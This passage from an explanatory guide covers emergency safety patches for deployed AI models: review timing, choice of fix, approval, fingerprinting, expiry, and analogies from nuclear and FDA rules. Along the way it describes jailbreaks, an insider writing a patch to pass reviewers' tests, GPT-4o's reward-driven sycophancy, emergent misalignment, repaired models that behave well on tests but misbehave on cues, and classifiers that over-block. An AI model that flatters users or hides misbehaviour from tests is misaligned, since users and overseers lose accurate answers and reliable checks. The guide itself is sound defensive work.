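The formula holds h constant, but the actual harm can jump overnight. If someone posts the jailbreak online on Saturday and h rises from 10 to 40 units a day, the fraction falls to 0.75, and the developer should stop testing and ship the fix. Harm can also fall. Beattie and colleagues expected the cost of leaving a flaw unpatched to rise as attack tools spread and to drop once attackers lost interest. Staff should redo the calculation whenever they rescore the jailbreak.

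A bigger problem is that the formula adds up averages. It gives the same expected loss, 42, for a fairly certain loss of 42 and for a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 42,000, but the difference matters a great deal if the larger loss is permanent. Once a model has given someone working instructions for a chemical weapon, no later patch can take them back. Ioannidis, Pym and Williams later modelled patch timing with utility theory, which can count one huge loss as worse than many small ones with the same total.

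If the jailbreak could cause permanent harm, the developer has reason to contain the failure immediately, even if doing so badly disrupts customers. The patch could also cause permanent harm, for instance by weakening the safeguard against weapons questions while fixing the one against hacking. In that case, staff should test the weapons safeguard before release, even if the formula gives a review time of zero. The formula works better for choosing between options once staff have ruled out those that could end in disaster.

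### Faults that no test looks for

The formula also assumes that reviewers would eventually find every fault, but in practice they find the kinds they have tests for. Suppose half of all bad fixes have a fault that no test covers. In the basic example, the best review time then drops from 2.2 days to 0.8, and the expected loss is 58, compared with 60 for immediate release. Waiting reduces the loss by so little because most of the remaining risk comes from faults the reviewers can't find.

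Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* that fixed benchmarks are poorly suited to finding unexpected changes. They instead give the old and new versions of a model the same prompts and have another model suggest how the answers differ. A separate model then tries to use each suggestion to tell which version wrote answers it hasn't seen, and the researchers discard suggestions that don't help.

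Comparing a model's responses to ordinary prompts before and after a patch could make a short review more useful, since nobody has to guess in advance what the patch might have broken. In a trial of this method, researchers secretly gave one version of a model a personality trait, using 36 traits in turn. The method identified the trait in every run, even when the prompts were about something else. It also found unexpected changes in models that other researchers had edited or retrained. The traits in the trial were strong, though, and a rare fault might not show up in a sample of ordinary prompts.

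### A patch written by someone hostile

An average error rate for hurried fixes describes honest mistakes. Even if that rate is 15%, p is close to 1 for a patch from an employee who wants to weaken a safeguard. The employee may know which tests the reviewers will run and can write the patch to pass them, which pushes k towards zero. D could also be much larger than for an accident, because the employee chose what to break.

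The same person may be able to influence the calculation. In the worked example, immediate release becomes the best choice once the harm exceeds 30 units a day. If an insider persuades colleagues that the harm is 35 units a day when it is really 10, the patch goes into production without review, and the formula appears to justify skipping the review.

Beattie and colleagues noted that even if every genuine patch worked perfectly, administrators would still have to check that an alleged patch was real, for example by its digital signature. A signature would stop an outsider's forgery but not an insider who is authorised to sign. So at least one person other than the author should examine every emergency patch, and the formula should determine only how much longer the review continues.

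### When full re-evaluation misses the fault

A longer review does not necessarily make a patch safer. OpenAI's normal tests did not stop the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users, and many of the faulty software fixes in the studies above had also gone through normal review. If a full re-evaluation would miss the same fault as a two-day check, the extra weeks only give attackers more time to exploit the unpatched model.

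Waiting for the next major version is worse still. In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) write that developers typically release major updates only once or twice a year, which leaves known safety flaws in use between releases. They propose releasing small patches in the meantime. Each patch is a short string of learned numbers placed before the user's input to steer the model towards the behaviour of a safer one. In their tests on toxic language, gender bias and harmful requests, the patches made models about as safe as versions given much heavier safety training. They checked for side effects by measuring fluency and, for the toxicity patches, scores on MMLU, the exam that failed to reveal the wrongful refusals in PatchBench.

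Review can continue after the patch goes live. A developer that releases after two days can run the remaining tests over the following weeks and roll back the patch if a test finds a problem. D would then cover only the damage done before the rollback, so the risk of early release would be lower than the formula gives. This works only if someone finishes the tests and a rollback can stop the damage.

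## Choosing the least risky fix that stops the harm

In an emergency, an engineer might consider five patches: rolling back the model, restricting access, adding or retuning a safety classifier, editing the system prompt, or training the weights further. Mistakes in some of these have much wider effects than mistakes in others, so the choice of patch largely determines how much testing it needs.

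| Fix | Time to deploy | How to undo it | What it can break | Review needed before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict access or switch off a feature | Minutes to hours | Switch it back on | The work of everyone who relied on it | A second person checks that no other way in remains open |
| Roll back to an earlier version | About a day | Release the newer version again | Safety fixes and features added since | Staff list those fixes and test for each |
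| Add or retune a classifier | Hours to build, up to 10 days to deploy | Switch it off or restore the old one | Harmless requests close to the blocked subject | Staff test variants of the attack and harmless requests on the same subject |
| Edit the system prompt | Hours | Restore the old text | Answers in any conversation | A colleague reads the edit, and staff compare answers before and after |
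| Train the weights further | Days to train, weeks to test | Restore the previous checkpoint | Behaviour on any subject | Full re-evaluation |

These times are rough estimates. The times for the first four fixes come mostly from cases at Anthropic and OpenAI. The last is a guess, because developers don't publish how long such training takes.

The developer should start at the top of the table and move down only if a fix wouldn't stop the harm or would do more harm than it prevents. Restricting access takes something away from users, and a rollback gives them a version the developer has already reviewed. A new classifier that runs alongside the existing ones can only block more than before. Editing the prompt or retraining the weights can make the model say new things to any user.

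The prompt edit ranks low even though an engineer can restore the old text in minutes. Somebody first has to notice that the edit went wrong, and no alarm goes off when a model gives worse answers. The ease of editing a prompt also attracts people who want to avoid review, as with the unauthorised edits to the prompt of Grok, SpaceXAI's model.

### Containment and its cost

Anthropic's shutdown of Fable 5 took only hours but cut off every user, and most failures need a narrower fix. If the Friday jailbreak works only when the model carries out long tasks by itself, the developer can switch off that feature and leave ordinary chat running.

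The developer can also keep the feature on for customers it has already checked. Anthropic vets some customers by hand and lets them use its models without the real-time classifiers, according to its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025). A developer with a list of such customers could keep serving them through the weekend, although anyone who had stolen a customer's login would also have access.

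The formula for review time left out the disruption that containment causes customers. In the worked example, containment stopped 9 of the 10 units of daily harm, so it is worthwhile as long as the disruption is less than 9 units a day. If the disruption is 4 units a day, the best review time drops from 6.8 days to 3.6 and the expected loss rises from 9 to 28, still well below the 42 without containment. Staff will probably overestimate the disruption, because customers complain about a missing feature within minutes, while the harm from a jailbreak may go unnoticed for months.

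### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT over 24 and 25 April 2025. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company expected the change to be subtle and didn't announce it. But the new version was sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

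Before the release, a few of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. But the offline tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI released it because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

None of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy. Some of its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but their work wasn't yet part of the release process. Nobody had told the expert testers to look for flattery either, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

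The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI's user trials rely partly on the same kind of rating, so a model trained to please users was likely to do well in them.

OpenAI monitored the new version over the weekend, and by Sunday it could see that something was wrong. Late that night it edited the system prompt, which it says quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it started restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. OpenAI was still testing new fixes when it first publicly explained the rollback.

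This order was sensible because the prompt edit limited the harm until the rollback could remove its cause, and a lasting fix could then go through ordinary testing. A classifier would have helped little, because the model could flatter people in any conversation and there was no particular kind of request to block. But OpenAI published no test results for the prompt edit, so it is hard to say how much it helped.

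### When a rollback doesn't help

The rollback worked because the update had introduced the fault. Rolling back would not stop the many jailbreaks that also work on earlier versions. For example, *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that a public jailbreak written for DeepSeek-V3.2 worked unchanged on its successor, V4-Pro.

An earlier version also lacks any fixes the developer has made since. Suppose engineers have retrained the model to close three jailbreaks in the past two months. A rollback reopens all three, and the people who used them may well try again. The developer can reduce this risk by storing the classifiers and the system prompt separately from the weights, so that staff can restore an old checkpoint and keep the newer classifiers running. They still need to test the combination, because the current prompt was tested on a different version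 of the model.

### Training a classifier on a few examples

If earlier versions have the same weakness, the next option is a classifier. On Friday night the engineers have perhaps one working example of the attack, and a classifier trained on that alone might learn little more than its wording. So they use another language model to write many imitations, each using the same trick to make a different harmful request. They train the classifier to tell these from harmless prompts, then choose how suspicious a request must look before the classifier blocks it.

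Peng, Michael and colleagues ran an early test of this approach in *Rapid Response* (2024). They tried six known kinds of attack on three models, including GPT-4o, each with a classifier checking what users sent. They gave each defence one or more successful examples of every kind of attack and up to 1,000 imitations. Then they attacked again, with new requests in the same style and with variants the defence hadn't seen. For instance, if the examples disguised a request in one type of code, the variant used another.

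Retraining the classifier worked best of the five defences they tried. With a single example of each kind of attack, it cut the success rate by an average of 99.6% for the familiar style and 93.6% for the unseen variants. Across both sets of attacks, about 12% succeeded when the classifier had trained only on repeats of the original examples, compared with about 1.3% when it had all the imitations.

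Filters that look for patterns in the text also did well against familiar attacks but much worse against the variants. Another defence added a protective instruction to the end of each user's message, which is somewhat like a prompt edit. Extra examples improved it little, and it let more attacks through than the retrained classifier did. This is another reason to rank a prompt edit below a classifier when the fault is a jailbreak.

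The retrained classifier refused only slightly more harmless requests than before, but the test was easy. The harmless requests came from the same collection of ChatGPT conversations that the researchers had used in training. The people who compiled that collection had also filtered out inappropriate content, so it probably contained few of the borderline questions that classifiers tend to block by mistake.

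Peng and colleagues add that a fast response suits attacks in which each success does limited harm, so it doesn't replace containment where the harm could be permanent.

### How classifier patches have worked in practice

Six months later Anthropic reported its own test of the method, using about 16,000 prompts that people had written to attack an earlier classifier. It trained on imitations of the older half and tested on the newer half, so the attackers had had time to change their approach. The attacks' success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. But on a set of advanced biology questions, the share of harmless requests the classifier blocked rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

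The new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes to create and another one to two hours to evaluate. Deploying one could take days, and Anthropic says fixes of this kind often take 1 to 10 days in total. An engineer who promises a classifier within the hour on Friday may therefore have it trained by then, but users may not get it until days later. Anthropic allows weeks or months for attacks that need an entirely new kind of defence.

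Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, also tried to automate the discovery of new attacks. They built a small classifier that flags requests unlike those in its training data and then learns from them. It needed a median of two training updates to reach its best performance against a new attack. Afterwards, its F1 score, which counts both missed attacks and wrongful blocks, was still about 85 out of 100 on familiar data.

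Its weakness is harmful content that looks ordinary. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested it on two kinds of misinformation written in plain language. The detector never flagged either kind, so the classifier never learned to block them.

Ming and colleagues describe a system that the technology company Sangfor has used since April 2026 to update its commercial classifier. For each new threat, staff spend about two hours confirming it and preparing at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless. When the threat is a new subject, such as help with gambling, the harmless examples are legitimate questions about that subject, so the classifier can't succeed by blocking the whole subject.

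The system releases the new classifier only if it scores at least 95 on the new threat and loses no more than 5 points on any earlier one. The cycle takes 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 hours when Sangfor's staff did the work by hand. In two months, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on the remaining one, an attack in a language with little training data, and staff took over.

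Each update starts again from the same base model and trains on everything the system has kept so far. Later versions don't build on a bad update, so staff can discard it completely. But the 5-point limit applies to each update separately, so several updates could together do more damage than the limit seems to allow. Across the six updates that Ming and colleagues published, the score on the first threat fell only from 96.7 to 96.2.

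The Sangfor figures come from the people who built the system, which handles only single requests and single exchanges. A few examples may help detectors catch conversations that turn harmful step by step. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) reports that two detectors for a model that reads both images and text failed on such conversations at first, then improved sharply after seeing 5 to 10 examples.

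Developers can block an attack much faster than they can work out how to allow everything else. Anthropic released Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, which probably explains many of the complaints about biology after the model's return in July. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company narrowed the block over several weeks. Staff rewrote the rules for what the classifier should allow, asked a range of experts for comments, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model fell by about 85%.

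Anthropic says that refining the safeguards first would have delayed general access to Fable 5 by weeks or months. An emergency classifier can also start broad and become more precise later, provided someone does the work of refining it. Improved figures need careful reading. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* claims 60% fewer wrongful blocks in cybersecurity, but this is partly because the company now lets the model look for software flaws, a task it used to block.

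A developer can save time by hiding a safeguard from users. Anthropic did this with one set of safeguards on Fable 5 and apologised within two days of the launch. In a statement that Willison (2026) quotes, the company explained that a visible safeguard has to be robust because users can probe it, whereas a hidden one can be narrower and ship sooner. It called this the wrong trade-off and promised to tell users whenever the safeguard sent their request to another model. Telling users also helps in an emergency, because they can't report a wrongful block they don't know about.

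### Why retraining the weights is the riskiest fix

Retraining should almost never go through the emergency route, because researchers have repeatedly trained models on one narrow subject and found changes in others.

The best-known example is emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025, after models they trained to write insecure code began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes the same effect in GPT-4o after training on bad advice about a single subject, such as car maintenance. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%.

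A safety patch would normally train the model on good examples, and training on good advice did not cause broad misalignment in GPT-4o. But someone working in a hurry may let bad examples into the data, and a mix of correct and incorrect data did cause broad misalignment when enough of it was wrong. Some patches also loosen a safeguard on purpose. A developer might do this a week after an emergency, to stop the model from refusing harmless requests.

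In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) trained two small models to stop refusing requests in one category and measured refusals in six others. After Mistral 7B was trained this way on a broad category called "safety", its refusal rate fell from 96.5% to 39.5% on a test of religious bias and from 67% to 10% on cybersecurity. As in PatchBench, the score on the MMLU exam hardly changed, dropping by about one point.

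The researchers then repeated the training with added examples of proper refusals in the other categories. Refusals on cybersecurity recovered fully, to 69.5%, but those on bias reached only 56.5%. Loosening refusals only on cybersecurity, a narrower target, did less damage. Refusals on "safety" fell from 94% to 64%, and most other categories changed little.

Reviewers have to test widely for now, but they may eventually be able to predict where such damage will appear. Mushtaq and colleagues found more of it between categories with similar internal representations in the model. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, used a model's internal activity before training to predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards.

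Retraining may be safer than these results suggest. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models. The models learned their intended task before they started to misbehave, so stopping training early avoided the problem in most cases and kept over 90% of task performance. However, the misalignment was stronger in larger models, so the largest commercial models may be at greater risk.

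Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents design retraining fixes for ten known failures, including deception. The best fixes greatly reduced the failures and largely preserved the models' general abilities. They also worked on a test that the agents hadn't trained against and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But the agents could check their work against existing public tests for those failures, and a newly discovered jailbreak may have no such test.

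Repairing a damaged model can be harder than it looks. In the GPT-4o experiments, training on 200 harmless examples completely suppressed the misalignment that insecure code had caused. But Dubiński and colleagues found that some repaired models pass standard tests and still misbehave when a prompt contains certain cues. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that even harmless prompts can act as cues, although the repairs made the bad behaviour less frequent. A model in that state could easily pass a two-day check, and the developer would then have no reason to restore the old checkpoint.

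The measurements are uncertain. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points to evidence that the measured rate of misalignment changes substantially when a different judge scores the same answers. The usual test also can't distinguish a misaligned model from one that has become less capable. The 40.7% for Llama is therefore a rough figure, though either misalignment or lost capability would be a reason not to ship the patch.

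### Open weights

None of these fixes reaches a copy of the model on somebody else's computer. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download and run them. The developer can't switch off those copies, change their system prompts or make the people running them use a classifier. It can release a safer version, but attackers can keep the old one. Struppek and colleagues point out that a jailbreak of such a model can therefore remain useful indefinitely.

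If the developer also offers the model through its own online service, it can patch that service in the usual way. It can warn other companies that host the model, and they can add their own classifiers. Neither step changes the copies people run privately, so the developer can keep a dangerous fault out of those copies only by catching it before release.

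## Approving the change and setting its limits

By Saturday morning, the engineers in the running example have a patch. Someone who hasn't worked on it has to decide whether it goes live, because the engineers have spent the night on one jailbreak and want it closed. The approval has to specify in advance what the patch may change and for how long.

### Who should approve

The security controls in SP 800-53, a catalogue published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), include dual authorisation, also known as two-person control. An older edition, which STIG Viewer reproduces, says that changes to chosen components "cannot occur unless two qualified individuals implement such changes". Both people need enough expertise to tell whether the change matches what the organisation approved, so a manager who has never trained a classifier wouldn't qualify.

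NIST leaves dual authorisation optional. Open Security Architecture's listing of the current NIST catalogue marks automatic records of access as required for high-risk systems, but not dual authorisation.

Requiring a minimum number of approvers doesn't ensure that any of them has the relevant expertise. UCF IT gives its chief information security officer a vote on the emergency board, but any two members can approve a change. Two managers from networks and applications could therefore approve a security patch without a security specialist taking part.

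The approver should be an engineer who knows the affected part of the system and did not work on the fix. The approver checks that the patch does what its author claims. A second person, the safety reviewer on call, checks whether it causes damage elsewhere and can refuse it. The developer should publish a rota in advance that names this reviewer and a backup, so that nobody can pick a colleague who is likely to agree. If a language model wrote the patch, the engineer who asked for it counts as the author. Another copy of the same model can't serve as the approver, because it may well make the same mistake.

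The power to refuse a patch means little if the head of the product can overrule a refusal. Only one named person, such as the head of safety, should be able to do so, and only with written reasons. That person shouldn't be responsible for the product's sales.

A refusal should block only the patch. Staff can still switch off the affected feature once a second person has checked that step. Otherwise, refusing would leave the jailbreak open, and the reviewer would be under heavy pressure to approve the patch. If neither the reviewer nor the backup answers the phone within, say, half an hour, the developer should contain the failure in the same way and wait for a reviewer.

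Small developers will find it hard to have someone who didn't work on the patch approve it. If only three people understand the classifiers and all three worked on the patch, nobody is left. The company could arrange an outside reviewer, or limit its emergency route to containment and rollback.

### Break-glass access

None of this helps if engineers can change the live system without approval. NIST's control CM-5, as quoted in STIG Viewer's *Access Restrictions for Change*, requires organisations to "define, document, approve, and enforce" restrictions on who can make changes. Outside an emergency, then, no engineer should be able to edit the live system prompt or swap a classifier by hand.

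Break-glass access, named after the pane that people smash to reach a fire alarm, is a prepared exception to that rule. An engineer requests it and gives the number of the approval record. The access system checks that the approver and the safety reviewer have both signed, then grants rights to only the one component in the record. It also alerts the security team and copies every command to a log that the engineer can't edit. The rights expire automatically after perhaps two hours.

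CM-5 also mentions change windows, which are the only times when anyone may change a system. A weekly window is no use in an emergency, but break-glass access is in effect a very short window that opens only with an approval. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *CM-5 Access Restrictions for Change* says the log is meant to support "after-the-fact actions" if an organisation discovers an unauthorised change. The log doesn't stop an engineer from misusing the two hours of access.

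The developer can keep sealed credentials for times when the approval system itself is down, but those credentials should allow only containment or a rollback. Deploying an untested classifier can wait until the approval system works again.

### What one approval covers

CSF Tools' *CM-3* describes a NIST control that requires an organisation to decide which types of change it controls, then review each proposal and approve or reject it "with explicit consideration for security and privacy impact analyses". The organisation must also document the decision and keep a record of the change. The control makes no exception for emergencies, so even a rushed patch needs a decision first.

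An AI developer's most important step is deciding which changes to control, and these should include changes to system prompts and classifier settings. Impact analysis works less well for AI models, because an analyst can learn far less from reading a change to a model than from reading one to a firewall. CM-3 also requires reviewers to consider security and privacy, but a model that flatters its users may threaten neither.

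An emergency approval needs tighter limits than CM-3 sets, because the approvers have only hours to decide. The record should first describe the fault narrowly enough that an outsider could check whether the patch stopped it. For example, the stated purpose could be "Stop the technique in report 0417 from making the model search for software flaws" rather than "Improve cyber safety", which would justify almost any change.

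The next step is to list everything the patch may alter, with all other changes off limits. A list of forbidden changes would be weaker, because an engineer in a hurry, or one with bad intentions, could make a change nobody had thought to forbid. For a new classifier, the list might contain the classifier file, the score at which it blocks a request, and the message users see when it does.

An emergency release should contain only the emergency fix, though engineers will be tempted to add others, especially if the ordinary queue is slow. If two changes go out together and something breaks, staff can't easily tell which one caused it, and reverting the release removes both. The GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users bundled several changes.

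### Tying the approval to a file

Someone could replace the approved file before release, even without bad intent. For example, an engineer might retrain the classifier with the same code and data, get slightly different weights and save them under the same name. Users would then get a different classifier from the one that was approved.

A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, prevents this. A standard method called SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, usually written as 64 characters. Changing a single weight changes about half of those bits, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint. The procedure has four steps:

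1. The testers compute the fingerprint of the file they tested.
2. The approver and the safety reviewer sign a record that contains it.
3. The deployment system computes the fingerprint again from the file it is about to install.
4. If the two numbers differ, the release stops.

The score at which the classifier blocks may be stored in a separate settings file, so someone could deploy the approved classifier with that score set too high to block anything. To prevent this, the developer lists every file in the release with its fingerprint, and the approvers sign the fingerprint of the whole list. They still have to judge the quality of the patch, since a harmful file also has a valid fingerprint.

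### What happens when the approval expires

The last limit is a date. When it arrives, the system reverts unless the patch has passed its post-hoc review.

Reviewing a patch that seems to work is rarely anyone's most urgent job, so the default for unreviewed patches will often apply. Suppose a developer ships 20 emergency patches a year and finishes 14 of the reviews on time. If unreviewed patches stay by default and nobody returns to the late reviews, 6 unreviewed patches are still running after one year and 12 after two. If they expire by default, anyone who wants to keep a patch has to get it reviewed. The default matters most when an insider ships a harmful patch, because if unreviewed patches stay, the insider only has to wait.

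Automatic reversal could bring back the original danger. If the new classifier turns off after four weeks, the jailbreak works again for anyone who saved the technique. An insider who wanted this to happen could stall the review until then.

A patch can expire without the developer having to return to the vulnerable system. The approval record can name a fallback that the developer has already tested and in which the fault does no harm, usually some form of containment. In the running example, the model would stop searching for software flaws altogether. The developer may have rejected that option on the first day as too disruptive, but the prospect of disruption gives managers a reason to finish the review. Stalling it would cause an outage rather than reopen the jailbreak.

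At expiry, the system should turn the containment on, check that it works, and only then remove the patch. If the check fails, the patch stays in place and the system calls the person on duty. The expiry should fall on a working morning, with warnings beforehand.

Sometimes the only way to contain a fault is to switch the model off. For example, a model can flatter people in any conversation, and returning to the previous version doesn't help if it did so too. In these cases, the procedure can allow one short extension, signed by the head of safety. Extensions and emergency approvals could both become habits, so a developer also needs to limit how often staff use the emergency route.

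An expiry date that comes too soon would make this worse. If full re-evaluation takes three weeks, a patch that expires after two days will force either a needless outage or an extension that nobody has thought through. A four-week limit would be more sensible.

### Emergency powers in a nuclear plant

Other fields have let people act before review for decades. A US nuclear plant's licence includes technical specifications, which limit how staff may operate the reactor. Under 10 CFR 50.54(x), published in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, staff may take "reasonable action that departs from a license condition or a technical specification" in an emergency. The action must be "immediately needed to protect the public health and safety", and no action within the rules that would give "adequate or equivalent protection" can be "immediately apparent".

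Paragraph (y) requires approval, "as a minimum, by a licensed senior operator" before anyone acts. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* explains that this sets the lowest rank that may approve. At a plant that has permanently shut down, a certified fuel handler may also give approval. The eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements* repeats the exception almost word for word in a separate part of the rules for commercial plants.

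The second condition would rule out many emergency changes to AI models. If the developer can stop the harm with something it has already reviewed, such as a rollback, it could not justify releasing an untested classifier unless the reviewed option would itself do serious harm. Paragraph (y) also gives the decision to a qualified person on site. AI developers have no equivalent licence, so they would have to decide for themselves who is qualified.

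The nuclear exception doesn't cover everything that feels urgent. Sometimes a plant briefly fails to meet a specification, and following the rule would force a shutdown with no safety benefit. The NRC's *Notices of Enforcement Discretion (NOEDs) for Operating Reactors and Gaseous Diffusion Plants* describes a separate arrangement for these cases, in which the regulator may choose not to enforce the rule. An AI developer faces something similar when a new classifier blocks too many harmless requests and angers customers. Loosening the classifier may be urgent for the business, but unless the blocking endangers someone, the change should wait for ordinary review.

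A separate paragraph, (dd), covers national security emergencies. It applies only if Congress has established the emergency by law or the president has done so by an order or directive, and the national security objectives must reach the plant through the NRC. A developer could similarly decide in advance that an official's ultimatum, like the one Anthropic received over Fable 5, starts an emergency assessment but can't replace an approval.

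Under another paragraph, (q), a plant may change its own emergency plan without the NRC's approval if it keeps an analysis showing that the plan remains just as effective. It must report the change within 30 days after it takes effect. A change that makes the plan less effective needs approval first. A developer could likewise use the emergency route to tighten safeguards but never to loosen them.

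The comparison fails because people understand reactors better than they understand AI models. A reactor operator who departs from the rules is working with equipment whose behaviour engineers have studied for decades, and is often trying to reach a known safe state. Switching off a model leads to a known safe state too, but installing a new classifier doesn't, because nobody knows exactly what it will block. A patch also keeps acting on every conversation after the emergency is over, so it needs an expiry date, which paragraph (x) doesn't set.

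### Medical devices and changes that "enhance safety"

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve the highest-risk medical devices before sale. Under the FDA's *PMA Conditions of Approval*, a manufacturer must also normally submit any change affecting safety or effectiveness for approval before making it. According to the FDA's *PMA Supplements and Amendments*, an exception in 21 CFR 814.39(d) lets the manufacturer make certain changes to labels or manufacturing before approval if they improve the safety of the device or its use.

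The FDA's *Modifications to Devices Subject to Premarket Approval (PMA)* (2008) lists four conditions:

- The manufacturer must plainly mark the submission and its cover "Special PMA Supplement – Changes Being Effected".
- The submission must give "a full explanation of the basis for the changes".
- The FDA must have acknowledged receiving it.
- The submission must state the date on which the change takes effect.

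The FDA calls the exception narrow and treats the change as temporary while it reviews the submission. But it sets no date for an unreviewed change to expire, so the change stays in place by default. A model patch should instead expire by default unless someone reviews it.

To add a warning to a label this way, the manufacturer also needs new information about safety, which the Code of Federal Regulations (2015) defines as "data, analyses, or other information not previously submitted to the agency". The FDA reasons that a company shouldn't use the fast route to reopen a question that the original review settled. AI developers could use the same rule. If the safety team knew about a weakness at launch and accepted it, nobody should be able to call it an emergency later without new evidence, such as a public post that explains how to exploit it.

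The FDA excludes all design changes, even one that would hold a heart implant more securely in a patient's chest, but it accepts some extra manufacturing steps. One company found traces of radioactive contamination on equipment for treating blood vessels and added a second station to wipe the wire. The FDA allowed this because the step made the device safer without affecting how well it worked.

By these standards, a new warning to users would qualify as an emergency change to a model, but retraining the weights would not. Adding a classifier alongside the existing ones affects how well the product works, because it blocks some harmless requests, even though it resembles an extra inspection step. For manufacturing changes of that kind, the FDA generally requires the company to give notice and wait 30 days. If the notice lacks the necessary evidence, the FDA can convert it into a 135-day review.

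The argument that a patch can skip review because it only makes the model safer is tempting but very hard to prove. A classifier that blocks attackers may also block a hospital's IT staff trying to fix the same vulnerability. A refusal during a conversation about suicide could do more harm than an imperfect answer. If blocked requests go to an older model, as they did with Fable 5, that model's answers have their own faults. Every repair in the PatchBench experiments had side effects on harmless prompts. By contrast, the wiping station affected only one wire in one factory, where an inspector could watch it work.

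The approver should therefore ignore general claims about safety and use test results to check whether the patch stops the stated fault and whether any damage was found in the areas tested. Damage elsewhere remains possible, which is one reason for the expiry date.

### Approving a type of patch in advance

For devices that use AI, the FDA also allows a predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer describes future updates. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and the company can then make those updates without a new application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). Some modifications still need a new application. According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a plan should contain the intended changes, the method for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment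 of their impact.

An AI developer can predict that it will need to retrain a classifier, even if it doesn't know what the next jailbreak will be. Its safety team could approve the retraining procedure in advance, including the tests and the pass marks. In an emergency, the approver would only have to check that the patch follows the procedure and has passed the tests. Sangfor's automated system, which uses fixed pass marks, already works somewhat like this.

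This is probably the most useful of the borrowed rules, because developers can make the hardest decisions when they are not in a hurry. However, the plan would not cover an attack that needs a new kind of defence. A developer that approves its own plan could also set the pass marks too low, whereas the FDA independently reviews a device manufacturer's plan. And a general-purpose model is harder to test than a device that only reads X-rays, because people use the model for almost anything.

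### A completed approval record

This record covers the patch in the running example, after someone posts the technique online on Saturday morning. All the details are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record | EC-031, opened Saturday 5 September 2026, 09:30, before any change to the classifiers |
| Fault | The technique in report 0417 makes the model search for software flaws that its safeguards should stop it from seeking. Staff reproduced it on Friday at 21:30. |
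| Why it can't wait | Someone posted the technique online on Saturday at 08:50. The severity score rose from 8 to 12 out of 16. |
| Containment in force | Long unattended tasks off since 09:10. The technique still works in ordinary chat, more slowly. |
| Why reviewed measures aren't enough | Earlier versions have the same weakness. Blocking all searches for flaws would stop the attack, but also stop customers from finding and repairing the flaws this weekend. |
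| Patch | One new classifier, running alongside the existing ones |
| May change (nothing else may) | The new classifier's file; its blocking score, set at 0.80; the message users see when it blocks a request |
| Test results | 3 of 400 variants of the attack got through. The classifier wrongly blocked 46 of 2,000 harmless coding requests (2.3%). |
| Not tested | Languages other than English; conversations of more than 20 messages |
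| Fingerprint of file list | SHA-256: 3b7e…c92d (the full record gives all 64 characters) |
| Author | D. Price, classifier engineer |
| Approver | H. Lund, engineer on call, who did not work on the patch. Signed 13:20. |
| Safety reviewer | S. Iyer, on call. Signed 13:45, on condition that long unattended tasks stay off until she agrees to restore them. |
| Break-glass access | P. Walsh, release engineer; new classifier only; 14:00 to 16:00; all commands logged |
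| Expiry | Thursday 1 October 2026, 10:00. Warnings go to the author, the reviewers and the head of safety on 24 and 30 September. |
| If review is unfinished at expiry | The system blocks all searches for software flaws, checks that the block works, then removes the classifier. |
| Extension | Once, for up to seven days, with written reasons from the head of safety |
| Post-hoc review | K. Brandt, who had no part in the patch, leads it. Decision to keep, replace or revert due Monday 28 September. |

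## Testing and releasing the fix within hours

On Saturday the engineers in the running example have about four hours to test a new classifier, while a full re-evaluation would take weeks. They can send thousands of prompts to a model in parallel, so running the tests takes little of that time. Reading the answers and trying to break the patch by hand take much longer, so the team needs to know in advance which checks to do first.

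Five checks are worth doing on every emergency patch. Times in the table start when the engineers have a patch running on a test system. The numbers are suggestions, not an industry standard.

| Check | First hour | First day | First week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported failure and close variants | The reported prompts, ten tries each; 100 variants | 400 variants; a tester who didn't write the patch tries to get past it | Other languages, long conversations, outside testers |
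| Earlier failures | One example of each | Several variants of each | The whole collection |
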